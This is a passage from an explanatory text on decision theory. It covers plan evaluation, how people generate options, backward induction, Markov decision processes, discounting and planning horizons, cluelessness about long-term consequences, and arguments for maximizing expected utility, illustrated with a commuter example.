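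Multiplying an option's expected utility by the chance of being able to try it gives wrong answers. Suppose you receive $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring you another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Action B would certainly bring you another $1. A is better, because it adds $5 on average. Yet multiplying the totals gives 0.5 × $20 = $10 for A and $11 for B. Pollock therefore discounts only what the action adds:

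value of A = P(can try A) × [EU(try A) − EU(do nothing, given that you can try A)]

The condition in the last term is needed because being able to try an action may itself be good news. For example, being able to turn a $20 note round in your hand is good news because it means you have $20, even though turning it achieves nothing.

Pollock proves that this formula ranks actions in the same order as the expected utilities of "conditional policies" of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing". Such a policy differs from doing nothing only when you can try A, so subtracting the expected utility of doing nothing cancels the cases in which you can't and leaves Pollock's formula.

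The commuter example shows a limit of these policies. Suppose she has now thought of taking the train, but there is a 20% chance of a rail strike, which she would hear about before leaving home. Staying at home is as bad as arriving late, so it has utility 0. Pollock's formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the train and 0.75 for the slow road, so the road scores higher. But if there were a strike, she would take the slow road rather than stay at home. Taking the train if it runs and the slow road if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.87, which is higher than either. Pollock mentions policies with this kind of fallback but sets them aside. Once the two-part plan is on her list, the ordinary expected-utility rule selects it.

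### Choosing among plans

A list of plans is much longer than a list of single acts. Suppose the commuter chooses between two roads each morning, and the radio reports each day whether the fast road was clear or jammed. She could choose all her roads in advance, or she could let each choice depend on the reports so far. In the second case, her plan must specify a road for one situation on the first day, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Over n days, that makes 2ⁿ − 1 situations, with two choices in each.

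| Days | Plans fixed in advance | Plans that depend on the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

Agents nevertheless need plans. Pollock's *Against Optimality* describes a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once might damage its springs, but may still have the highest expected utility of any single trip. Making two trips with one metal each may be better, but neither trip would rank first on its own, so the agent has to evaluate them together.

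Pollock then argues that agents cannot sensibly choose plans by ranking them all, because almost any plan has a competitor that scores higher by achieving something extra. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. With invented figures, delivering it to the first office is worth 10, delivering it to the second is worth 8, and recharging the battery afterwards adds 5. Delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 13, which beats delivering to the first office alone. Delivering to the first office and then recharging is worth 15, but a rival plan with another errand added can beat that too. If a rational agent may adopt only a plan that no competitor beats, the robot can hardly ever adopt one.

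"Universal plans", which cover everything an agent will do for the rest of its existence, avoid this difficulty because nothing can be added to them. But no realistic agent could construct one, as Savage had already conceded. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10⁹⁰. By comparison, Pollock cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

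The robot's difficulty comes from comparing plans of different scope. If it can recharge after either delivery, recharging belongs in both plans or in neither, and the first office scores 2 points higher either way. When there are finitely many actions and a fixed number of steps, at least one plan has the highest expected utility. Pollock accepts that the best plan can be well defined in such "toy problems", but he denies that the real world comes divided into them. A best plan for a small problem need not be part of the best plan for a larger one. For example, if the charger is next to the second office, the robot may go to the wrong office if it leaves the battery out of the comparison. This is a good reason to be careful about what to leave out, but it does not show that plans covering the same period and concerns cannot be ranked.

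The huge number of possible plans is a reason not to list them all, but an agent can sometimes find the best plan without a list. In Pollock's own example, a table holds 300 numbered blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each block removed earns $100, and each push costs $2. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, in which case the arm succeeds only one time in ten. Otherwise it always succeeds. You have 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes you may pay $1 to see which blocks are left. A universal plan would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, and none of the planning programs Pollock surveyed could solve the problem. The people he asked quickly found the answer, which is to push each button once and never look.

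A short calculation shows that they were right. The first push on a block succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53 on average. If a block is still there after a push, it must be greasy, and another push is worth only $8. No push can be worth more than $53, and the simple plan earns that average 300 times, or $15,900 in all. The example supports Pollock's claim that agents should not try to plan for every situation, but it also shows that they can sometimes prove that a plan is the best one.

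Pollock proposes that agents improve the plans they already have. He calls the combination of all the plans an agent has adopted but not yet carried out its "master plan". A change to the master plan is rational if it raises the plan's expected utility. For example, a robot truck that finds a cheaper filling station should add the new stop and delete the old one. Thirty plans with ten conditional instructions each give a master plan of 300 instructions, while a universal plan would have to cover at least the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of their conditions. Pollock's agent replaces a plan whenever it finds a better one, unlike an agent that stops searching once it has a plan that is good enough.

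This makes planning manageable, but the agent still has to think of the improvements. A commuter who considers only roads can apply Pollock's rule for years without discovering the train. Pollock recognises that a complete theory must explain where the candidate changes come from. He suggests that the agent work backwards from a goal, asking what would achieve it, then what would make that possible, until it reaches something it can already do. He also lets agents plan for goals they may acquire later, as when a traveller in tiger country carries a gun before any tiger appears.

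### How many good options people miss

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma measured how well people come up with actions. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes studies in which participants suggested solutions to a university's parking shortage. The researchers grouped the suggestions into types, such as building new car parks or encouraging car pools, and had students and experts rate how useful they were. In one study, one group could earn up to $1 for each action, depending on its quality, a second received 50 cents for each action regardless of quality, and a third received no such payment.

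Participants paid for quality did about as well as unpaid participants, and those paid for quantity did somewhat better. But participants typically produced only two or three good actions out of at least 25, and were unlikely to think of the best ones. They also underestimated how many they had missed. When the researchers asked how many good actions remained, the median answers were between 2.5 and 3. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, which patients don't notice. He suspected that the same memory failures that keep people from thinking of more actions also keep them from realising how many there are.

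Pairs who discussed the parking shortage face to face did not do significantly better than one person alone. Pooling the lists of two people who had worked separately gave better results than discussion. In a third arrangement, two people in different rooms saw each other's ideas on a screen and believed a computer program was producing them. These pairs came up with 41% more actions than the pooled pairs, but about two thirds of the extra actions were minor variations, and their overall score was not significantly higher.

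Returning to the problem after a week did little good either, as participants mostly varied their earlier ideas. Broad hints were more useful. People could think of specific ways to carry out a general strategy, but when given specific examples, they were poor at seeing the strategy behind them and using it to find others. This fits Bond and colleagues' finding that categories helped people think of objectives more than a few sample objectives did.

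Some people are much better at generating possible actions. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) gave graduate students in psychology one problem in their field and another for which their training should have been of little use. The students did very well on both. They also scored about twice as high as a comparison group of undergraduates on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, so it is unclear from this study how much expertise contributes. In the wider research programme, the best of the strong divergent thinkers came close to the researchers' conservative estimate of the best possible performance.

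These results don't show how much people lose by missing good actions. A university can build a car park and promote car pools at the same time, so it may lose something with each good action it misses. The commuter needs only one way to get to work, so missing 22 good ones would do her no harm if the best were among the three she thought of.

### When to keep looking

How much a search can gain depends on how good the known options are. The commuter's slow road has a utility of 0.75 and the best possible outcome has a utility of 1, so finding a better option can gain her at most 0.25 per trip. Suppose ten minutes with a map would give her a one-in-five chance of finding the train, which is 0.15 better than the slow road. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 per trip. If searching would make her late this morning, she would lose 0.75, so she should take the slow road. But if she will make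 the same journey many times and her utilities add up over the days, the expected gain makes up for that loss after 25 trips. She could also search in the evening, when spending ten minutes would lose her almost nothing.

A first idea is good enough when no alternative would be much better, or when the choice is minor and will not come up again. A habit that has worked well can supply such an idea, but it can lead to worse choices when circumstances change. For example, a driver who never reconsiders her route has no reason to check whether a new railway line would serve her better.

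The least reliable figure in this calculation is the one-in-five chance of finding something better. Participants in the parking studies thought about three good actions remained when there were more than 20. Someone who makes the same error will stop too early, even if she weighs the time against the gains correctly. The studies also suggest that continuing along the same line of thought will mostly produce variations on it. The commuter would probably do better to ask a few colleagues, separately, how they get to work than to spend another ten minutes thinking about roads.

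## Consequences over time

The commuter's table ends when she arrives at work, which is sensible if today's choice makes no difference to tomorrow. Suppose she has to make the trip on two days, and that whatever jams the fast road, such as a burst water main, lasts through both. Without traffic reports, she can find out whether the fast road is jammed only by driving it. Her credence that it is clear is still 0.7, and her total utility is the sum of her utilities for the two days.

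For a single day she should take the slow road, which is worth 0.75 compared with 0.7 for the fast one. Over two days she should start with the fast road, because what she learns on the first day helps her choose on the second.

### Solving a decision tree from the end

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur. Each choice point has a branch for every available action, and each chance point has a branch for every possible event, labelled with its probability. To solve the tree by backward induction, the agent starts with the last choices and finds the best action at each one, along with its expected utility. She then treats each of these choices as an outcome with that value, and works back one step at a time until she reaches the present.

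The commuter can reach the second morning in three ways:

| First day | What she knows on the second day | Best road on the second day | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road, clear (0.7) | It is clear | Fast (1) | 2 |
| Fast road, jammed (0.3) | It is jammed | Slow (0.75) | 0.75 |
| Slow road | Nothing new | Slow (0.75) | 1.5 |

Starting with the fast road has an expected total of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 1.625, compared with 1.5 for taking the slow road both days. She gives up 0.05 on the first day and gains 0.175 on the second. If she waits until the second day to try the fast road, her expected total is only 1.45, because she has no later trip on which to use what she learns. With two trips, the fast road is worth trying first if the chance that it is clear is above 0.6, whereas with only one trip that chance must be above 0.75.

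Backward induction works only if the agent predicts her own later choices correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a "sophisticated" planner, who asks what she will be inclined to do at each later point, with a "naïve" one, who assumes she can follow any path through the tree. Both would choose the same plan in the commuter's case, because the commuter will want the same things tomorrow as today.

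### Markov decision processes

Different paths through a tree often lead to the same situation. A driver who has reached a bridge faces the same roads ahead whether she came past the park or past the station, yet the tree repeats all the later branches for each route. Computer scientists avoid the repetition by describing the problem as a Markov decision process. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, define one by five components:

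- S, the set of states the agent may be in;
- A, the set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the transition probability, which is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s;
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future.

T and R together are the agent's world model. The agent's actions help determine which state comes next, whereas the states in Savage's tables had to be independent of the agent's choice.

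The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz considers a world with 100 possible states at any time. It has 100¹⁰ possible histories of ten states, far too many to store a probability for each. Under the Markov assumption, an agent with a fixed plan needs at most 100 probabilities for the first state and 10,000 for each of the nine transitions, or 90,100 in all.

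The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the value of each state:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards that the agent can obtain from state s onwards. In the formula, maxₐ means that the agent takes the action with the highest total in the brackets, and Σ adds up the results for every possible next state s′. The best action therefore has the highest sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of where it leads. V(s′) includes all later rewards, so an agent that knows the values needs to look only one step ahead.

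V appears on both sides of the equation. If the problem has a last step, the agent can calculate the values by working backwards from it, as with a tree. If there is no last step, the agent can start with a guess for every state and apply the equation repeatedly. When γ is below 1, the largest error after each round is at most γ times the largest error before it, so the guesses approach the true values.

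Suppose the commuter will drive to work indefinitely, the condition of the fast road never changes, and γ is 0.9. She may know the road is clear, know it is jammed, or not know which.

- If she knows it is clear, V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10.
- If she knows it is jammed, she takes the slow road, so V = 0.75 + 0.9V and V = 7.5.
- If she does not know, trying the fast road is worth 0.7 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.3 × (0 + 0.9 × 7.5) = 9.025. Taking the slow road once and trying the fast one tomorrow is worth 0.75 + 0.9 × 9.025, or about 8.87.

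She should try the fast road at once.

These three "states" describe what she knows, not the road itself, which is either clear or jammed all along. When an agent cannot observe the full state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its description also includes the observations the agent may receive and the probability of each one in each state. The agent can't look up V(s) because it doesn't know s, so it works with a belief b, which assigns a credence to every possible state:

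V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the average reward for action a given the agent's credences, o is a possible observation, and b′ is the belief the agent would hold after doing a and observing o. An action can now be worth taking partly because it leads to a better-informed belief, without a separate reward for curiosity. The difficulty is that even a world with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs, one for each credence between 0 and 1.

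### Omohundro's formula

Omohundro states the procedure in a form that needs neither the Markov assumption nor separate rewards. At each step from 1 to n, his agent receives a sensory input S and then takes an action A. The rational action at step t is the Aₜ that gives the highest value of

Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) × P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₜ, Aᴿₜ₊₁, …, Aᴿₙ)

where the sum covers every possible sequence of later inputs Sₜ₊₁, …, Sₙ. (Omohundro's own version has Aᴿₜ in place of Aₜ, an apparent slip that would make the definition circular.) The inputs up to Sₜ and the actions before Aₜ are in the past, so they are fixed. U scores the whole sequence of inputs from the first to the last. P is the prior probability of that sequence, meaning the probability the agent gave it before observing anything. The superscript R marks later actions that the agent will choose by the same formula, each in the light of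 the inputs it has received by then. To evaluate an action now, the agent therefore has to solve the later steps first, which is backward induction again.

Suppose the commuter took the fast road on the first day and arrived early. If she takes it again, she will arrive early twice. That sequence has a utility of 2 and a prior probability of 0.7, so the formula gives 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The slow road gives 1.75 × 0.7 = 1.225, so she should take the fast road again. If she had arrived late, the fast road would give 0 and the slow road 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. Adding the best result in each case gives 1.4 + 0.225 = 1.625 for starting with the fast road, the same as in the tree.

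She did this without revising her credence of 0.7. After an early arrival she should be certain that the road is clear, and the two roads would then score 2 and 1.75. The formula's figures are these two scores multiplied by 0.7, so the same road still scores higher. This is why Omohundro, who calls it "The Formula for Intelligence!" in a set of slides, can say that the formula includes Bayesian inference, along with search and deliberation.

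Because U applies to the whole sequence, the formula can represent the commuter's taste for variety directly. A Markov reward can do this only if the state includes the road she took last. The drawback is that the agent has to consider every sequence of inputs and actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with n.

A less obvious limitation is that two futures with the same inputs always receive the same utility. A missile-defence system that scored only its radar readings would rate a sky full of rockets as highly as an empty one if a faulty screen showed no rockets. Parents who want their children to do well after the parents' own deaths care about something they will never perceive. To represent such aims, U has to apply to states of the world, and the agent then needs probabilities for those states as well as for its inputs.

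### Horizons and discount factors

The number of steps n sets the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future it traces consequences. A discount factor reduces the weight of later consequences gradually:

U = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

where u₀ is today's utility, u₁ tomorrow's, and so on. If γ is 1, every day counts equally. If it is 0, only today counts. For the two-day commuter, starting with the fast road is worth 0.7 + 0.925γ and taking the slow road twice is worth 0.75 + 0.75γ. The fast road is the better start when 0.175γ exceeds 0.05, which means when γ is above about 0.29. Only a very impatient commuter would decline to find out.

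Planning programs often convert a discount factor into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and 0.99 to 100. The commuter who drives indefinitely with γ = 0.9 shows why this is reasonable. Her value of 9.025 equals what she would expect from ten days without discounting if she tried the fast road first.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted sum in 1937 as a simple model of how people weigh present against future, although he doubted that it was accurate or that people ought to follow it. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived this kind of utility from conditions on preferences, of which the most relevant here are separability and stationarity. Preferences are separable if the agent's choice between two futures doesn't depend on what happens on the days when they are identical. They are stationary if, when two futures share the same first day, removing that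 day and moving everything else one day earlier doesn't change which future the agent prefers. Schwarz points out that a designer who assumes both conditions needs to store only one value for each state and a single discount factor. The commuter's taste for variety violates separability. A constant γ keeps the relative weight of any two days the same as they approach, whereas other patterns of discounting can make an agent reverse its own plans.

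None of this shows that later benefits deserve less weight. In 1928, two years after he began the modern theory of choice, Ramsey considered how much a nation should save. He rejected discounting later enjoyments as "ethically indefensible" and said it arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination" (quoted in Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, 2025). Even low discount rates have drastic effects over long periods. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 23,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

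Ramsey's objection doesn't apply to discounting for the chance that later consequences never happen. Suppose the commuter cares about both days equally, but after the first trip her employer may tell her to work from home. Starting with the fast road is worthwhile if the second trip has more than about a 29% chance of happening. The arithmetic is the same as with impatience, but here γ represents a belief, so evidence about the employer's plans should change it.

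A cut-off can hide both benefits and costs. If the commuter plans only one day at a time, she will choose the slow road every morning and never discover whether the fast road is clear. Over ten days she can expect 7.5 instead of 9.025, although each morning's calculation is correct for that morning. An owner who never services her car seems to save money if her horizon ends before the engine fails. Chess programs reduce this problem by estimating how good the position is where they stop looking ahead, but a poor estimate can still hide later costs.

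Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent with an accurate model can lose by planning with a discount factor γ lower than the true one, γ*. The loss is at most the largest possible reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ*) − 1/(1 − γ). If γ* is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 90 times the largest reward, while even a perfect agent could collect at most 100 times that reward. This guarantee is weak because an agent could still lose almost everything if the large rewards come late. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that guarantee smaller losses.

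### When the world model is wrong

Looking further ahead takes more computing time, but it can make the plan worse only if the model is inaccurate. Suppose the commuter thinks a road that is clear today has a 98% chance of being clear tomorrow, when the true figure is 90%. Her forecast for tomorrow is off by 8 percentage points, but she puts the chance that the road stays clear for ten days in a row at 82%, when the true figure is 35%. Her errors compound because each step of the forecast starts from the result of the last.

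A bad forecast can make the longer plan worse than the shorter one. In the two-day example, suppose that jams don't last, and the fast road has a fresh 70% chance of being clear each morning. The commuter, who still believes they last, tries the fast road first. If it is clear, she takes it again, expecting to score 1, but her true expected score is 0.7. If it is jammed, she takes the slow road and scores 0.75. Her true expected total is 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 1.415. If she had planned one day at a time, she would have taken the slow road twice and scored 1.5.

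Jiang and colleagues studied this effect when an agent has to estimate its model from limited data. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, and set the true discount factor at 0.99. For each problem they produced data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short sequences of random actions, and estimated the transition probabilities and rewards from each set. They then found the best policy for the estimated model using various discount factors, and tested each policy in the original problem.

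Planning with the true discount factor of 0.99 gave worse results than planning with a lower one. On average, the best factor for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of fewer than three steps. The best factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost all the individual problems.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that a long horizon lets the agent overfit, or adapt its plan to accidents in the data. When γ is 0, transitions don't matter, so only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be best, barring ties. As γ rises, more policies are best under at least one set of transition probabilities, until almost every policy is. This gives the agent many more ways to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in its estimates. Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the total loss. The bound adds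 the loss from a short horizon, given above, to a term for estimation error. That term grows with γ and falls with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it.

The bound explains the pattern but is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. For problems of the size they tested, with 20 observations of each action in each state and a planning factor of 0.9, it allows a loss of more than 170 times the largest reward, although no policy can lose more than 100 times that amount. They also tested a more practical method, which estimates one model from part of the data and a second from the rest, then picks the discount factor whose policy from the first model does best in the second. This came close to the best fixed factor for every amount of data.

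The horizons were very short partly because few actions in these problems had effects that lasted long enough for planning to help. Rewards were random, and each action could lead to any of five of the ten states. But a second experiment supports the general pattern. It used RockSample, a standard test problem about a rover looking for valuable rocks. The planning program had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures from it. Intermediate planning depths scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

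A single horizon may not suit every situation, since a model can be reliable in one place and poor in another. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), a program learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and looks further ahead where they accumulate slowly. The paper reports that this program learned significantly more efficiently than those it was compared with. Similarly, a commuter could plan a week ahead on roads she knows and a day ahead in a new city.

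### The far future

Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends on how good its consequences are. If all consequences count, however distant, no time horizon seems long enough for judging an action. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves consequentialists clueless about what they should do. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, retells Lenman's example of Richard, a bandit in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman named Angie. She was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so without Richard's mercy, Hitler's crimes would not have happened.

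Much smaller acts can also change who will exist. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which child they have. That child's actions affect others, and so on for as long as there are people. The difference between the lives of two possible children is probably much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

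Greaves argues that these distant effects, some good and some bad, almost certainly won't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others, the total's typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, the total is on average about 80 units from zero. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better in the end.

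But the procedure only requires choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which may not be the one that turns out best, as the trapped miners example showed. Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Suppose that helping has a foreseeable benefit of 1, and that the difference in unforeseeable effects follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 100. Helping then has about a 50.4% chance of turning out better, but its expected advantage is still 1.

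Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if applied without restriction. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, red gets a credence of one half when we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much less when we divide them into a long list of colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false. She argues that some restricted version must be true, since medical statistics depend on similar assumptions, and that it clearly applies to pairs of stories differing only in which act comes first.

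Other replies to Lenman defend acting on the benefits we can foresee. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) observe that a life does not lose value because other lives are also at stake. In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), Cowen argues that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even if the long-run results vary enormously. Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act.

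Shiller questions whether ordinary acts affect the distant future as much as Lenman supposes. If many events are genuinely a matter of chance, an act leaves open a vast number of futures, and the mix of good and bad ones may be almost the same whatever the agent does. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the chance of drawing it after a fair shuffle. Richard's mercy may likewise have made Hitler's birth possible without making it more likely that someone like Hitler would come to power. This argument requires an indeterministic world, because a deterministic one has no such chances. Greaves's reply works in either kind of world, since it concerns the agent's credences.

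### Effects that do not cancel

Greaves thinks that cluelessness is a more serious problem when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. The effects of a change in population could also outweigh the direct benefit of the nets.

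In Kollin and colleagues' numerical version, the alternative to bednets is the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The effect on future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. If the donor funds the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, so the expected total is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor funds bednets, that probability, p, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, so the expected total is 60 − 150p, which ranges from 15 down to −60. The bednets are better if p is below 0.36 and worse if it is above. A donor who can't narrow down p can't say which charity has the higher expected value, even though the bednets do ten times as much good for the children.

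They propose to "bracket" the effects about which the donor is clueless and decide based on the rest. In this example, she would set aside future generations and choose the bednets. Bracketing differs from discounting because people may be more clueless about some near effects than about some distant ones. A serious drawback is that bracketing can produce circular preferences, which may lead an agent through a series of choices that lose value without gaining anything in return. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version for sequences of choices that avoids this.

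A defender of the standard account can instead tell the donor to settle on a single value of p and maximise. Greaves admits that this reply may be correct. She also points out that choosing a degree, taking a job or having a child involves the same kind of conflict between reasons, and that most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. But people can choose easily without having good grounds for their choice. If the donor picks p = 0.35, she should buy bednets, and if she picks 0.37, she should grant a wish. When her evidence can't distinguish between these numbers, the result of the calculation is as arbitrary as her choice of p.

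Philosophers still disagree about how far an action's long-term consequences can guide decisions. Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem of cluelessness is worse than she believes. Schwitzgebel concludes in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024) that expectations about what happens more than a billion years from now should not influence our decisions at all, because nobody can be justified in expecting an action to do appreciable good that far ahead. Hájek questions in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024) whether there is always a fact about what the total consequences of an action not taken would have been.

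An agent may leave some consequences out of the calculation because they haven't thought of them. An agent who suspects this can add a catch-all outcome, "something I haven't considered", and give it some credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest estimating that credence from how often such surprises have occurred before. This could work for a commuter who has travelled the same roads for years. It is much harder for someone tracing the effects of a donation over centuries, who has no comparable record and would also have to estimate how good or bad the unknown outcome is.

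## Choosing an action, and the arguments for maximising expected utility

In the fourth step, the agent uses its options, outcomes and probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option. It then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, or any of the best if several tie. For the commuter, that is the slow road, which has an expected utility of 0.75, compared with 0.7 for the fast road.

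The rule ranks options only by this average. Two options with the same expected utility count as equally good even if one is safe and the other is a gamble, and even if the agent knows the probabilities for one and has only guessed them for the other. Most disputes about the rule concern whether a rational agent may care about such differences.

### The action most likely to succeed

The action "most likely" to meet the goals, in Omohundro's everyday wording, is not always the one with the highest expected utility, as the mushroom example showed. The two also differ for the commuter if arriving on time has a utility of only 0.6 for her. The fast road then has the higher expected utility, 0.7 to 0.6, but the slow road is still more likely to get her there by the start of the meeting.

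The two rules agree if the target is itself uncertain. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed this for lotteries with known probabilities, and Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, did the same for Savage's theory. Suppose the commuter's boss sometimes wants people there early, and she doesn't know what he wants today. Her credence is 0.6 that arriving on time will satisfy him and 0.4 that only arriving early will. The slow road then has a 0.6 chance of satisfying him. The fast road has a 0.7 chance, because arriving early always satisfies him and arriving late never does. These chances equal the expected utilities. In general, the two rules rank options identically when

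U(x) = P(x is at least as good as T)

where T is the unknown target. An analyst can read any utility function that runs from 0 to 1 in this way. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use the idea to explain risk aversion: someone who thinks a modest sum will probably be enough has little reason to gamble it for a larger one. They suggest that T might be a threshold the agent knows only roughly, the value of walking away from the decision, or what a person in her position can fairly expect. They admit that none of these readings fully convinces them.

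The target also has to be independent of the results. Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate this with inflation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor needs a return of 10% if inflation is high and 5% if it is low, and that the two are equally likely. Fund A returns 10% when inflation is high and 5% when it is low, so it always meets the target. Fund B does the reverse, so it meets the target only half the time. But both funds offer an even chance of 5% or 10%, so any utility function for returns gives them the same expected utility. Measuring both the returns and the target after inflation can solve the problem.

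None of this justifies Omohundro's wording. His first step requires clearly specified goals, whereas the equivalence holds only for a target that the agent doesn't know. The commuter may also know exactly what her boss wants and still prefer to be early, in which case the uncertain target is only a way of describing her preferences.

### The long run

By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent repetitions of the same gamble will very probably be close to the expected value. Suppose that arriving on time is again worth 0.75 and that the fast road has a fresh 70% chance of being clear each morning. On a single day, the fast road has a 70% chance of turning out better than the slow one. Over 100 days, the chance that always taking the fast road does at least as well as always taking the slow one falls to about 16%, and over 1,000 days it is below 0.1%.

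This is a good reason to take the slow road every day for years. It is less clear why it should matter to someone making the trip once, since the fast road will probably turn out better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times at most. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz replies that the decisions need not be alike. Maximising expected utility in each of many different decisions is likely to give a high total utility if their results are independent and the stakes aren't too extreme.

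Independence often fails, however. A patient who is still ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to be ill after the next, because the bacteria may be resistant. The utilities also have to add up, and with money they often don't, because a gambler's tenth prize of $1 million usually matters much less to her than the first. Even when both conditions hold, a good result is very probable but not certain, so anyone who follows the rule for that reason is already assuming something about how to act when success is uncertain.

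Schwarz gives the example of a startup that has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing, so each pound returns two on average. An investor who puts in everything she has, ten times in a row, has an expected fortune of 1,024 times her starting money, but only about a one in ten million chance of having anything left. If she instead receives a fresh £100,000 each year and invests only that, she has an 89% chance of ending up with at least the £1 million she could have saved.

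Maximising expected utility doesn't necessarily mean choosing the first strategy, because most people's utility rises more slowly than their wealth. But an agent whose utility is proportional to money would have to stake everything each time to maximise expected utility, and the long-run argument doesn't support that choice.

Some gambles don't have a finite average payoff. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. A game of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ and pays $2ⁿ, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play. Diminishing utility of money removes the problem for dollar prizes, but it returns if the prizes are amounts of utility. It can't arise for an agent with a best and a worst possible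 outcome, because no prize can have more utility than the best outcome.

### What the representation theorems leave open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to single choices and doesn't depend on the long run. It proves that preferences satisfying its axioms fit the expected-utility formula. To turn this into an argument for maximising expected utility, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two premises that the theorem doesn't prove. The first is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and the second is that anyone whose preferences fit the formula really has the credences and utilities in it.

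The same preferences fit other formulas. Suppose we describe the commuter as having a degree of belief of 0.49 that the fast road is clear and 0.09 that it is jammed. These numbers add up to 0.58, so they are not probabilities. But if she takes the square root of each before using it as a weight, she gets 0.7 and 0.3 and makes the same choices. We can't tell from her choices alone which description is right. We also can't tell whether she is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target, a point Bordley and LiCalzi make about anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms.

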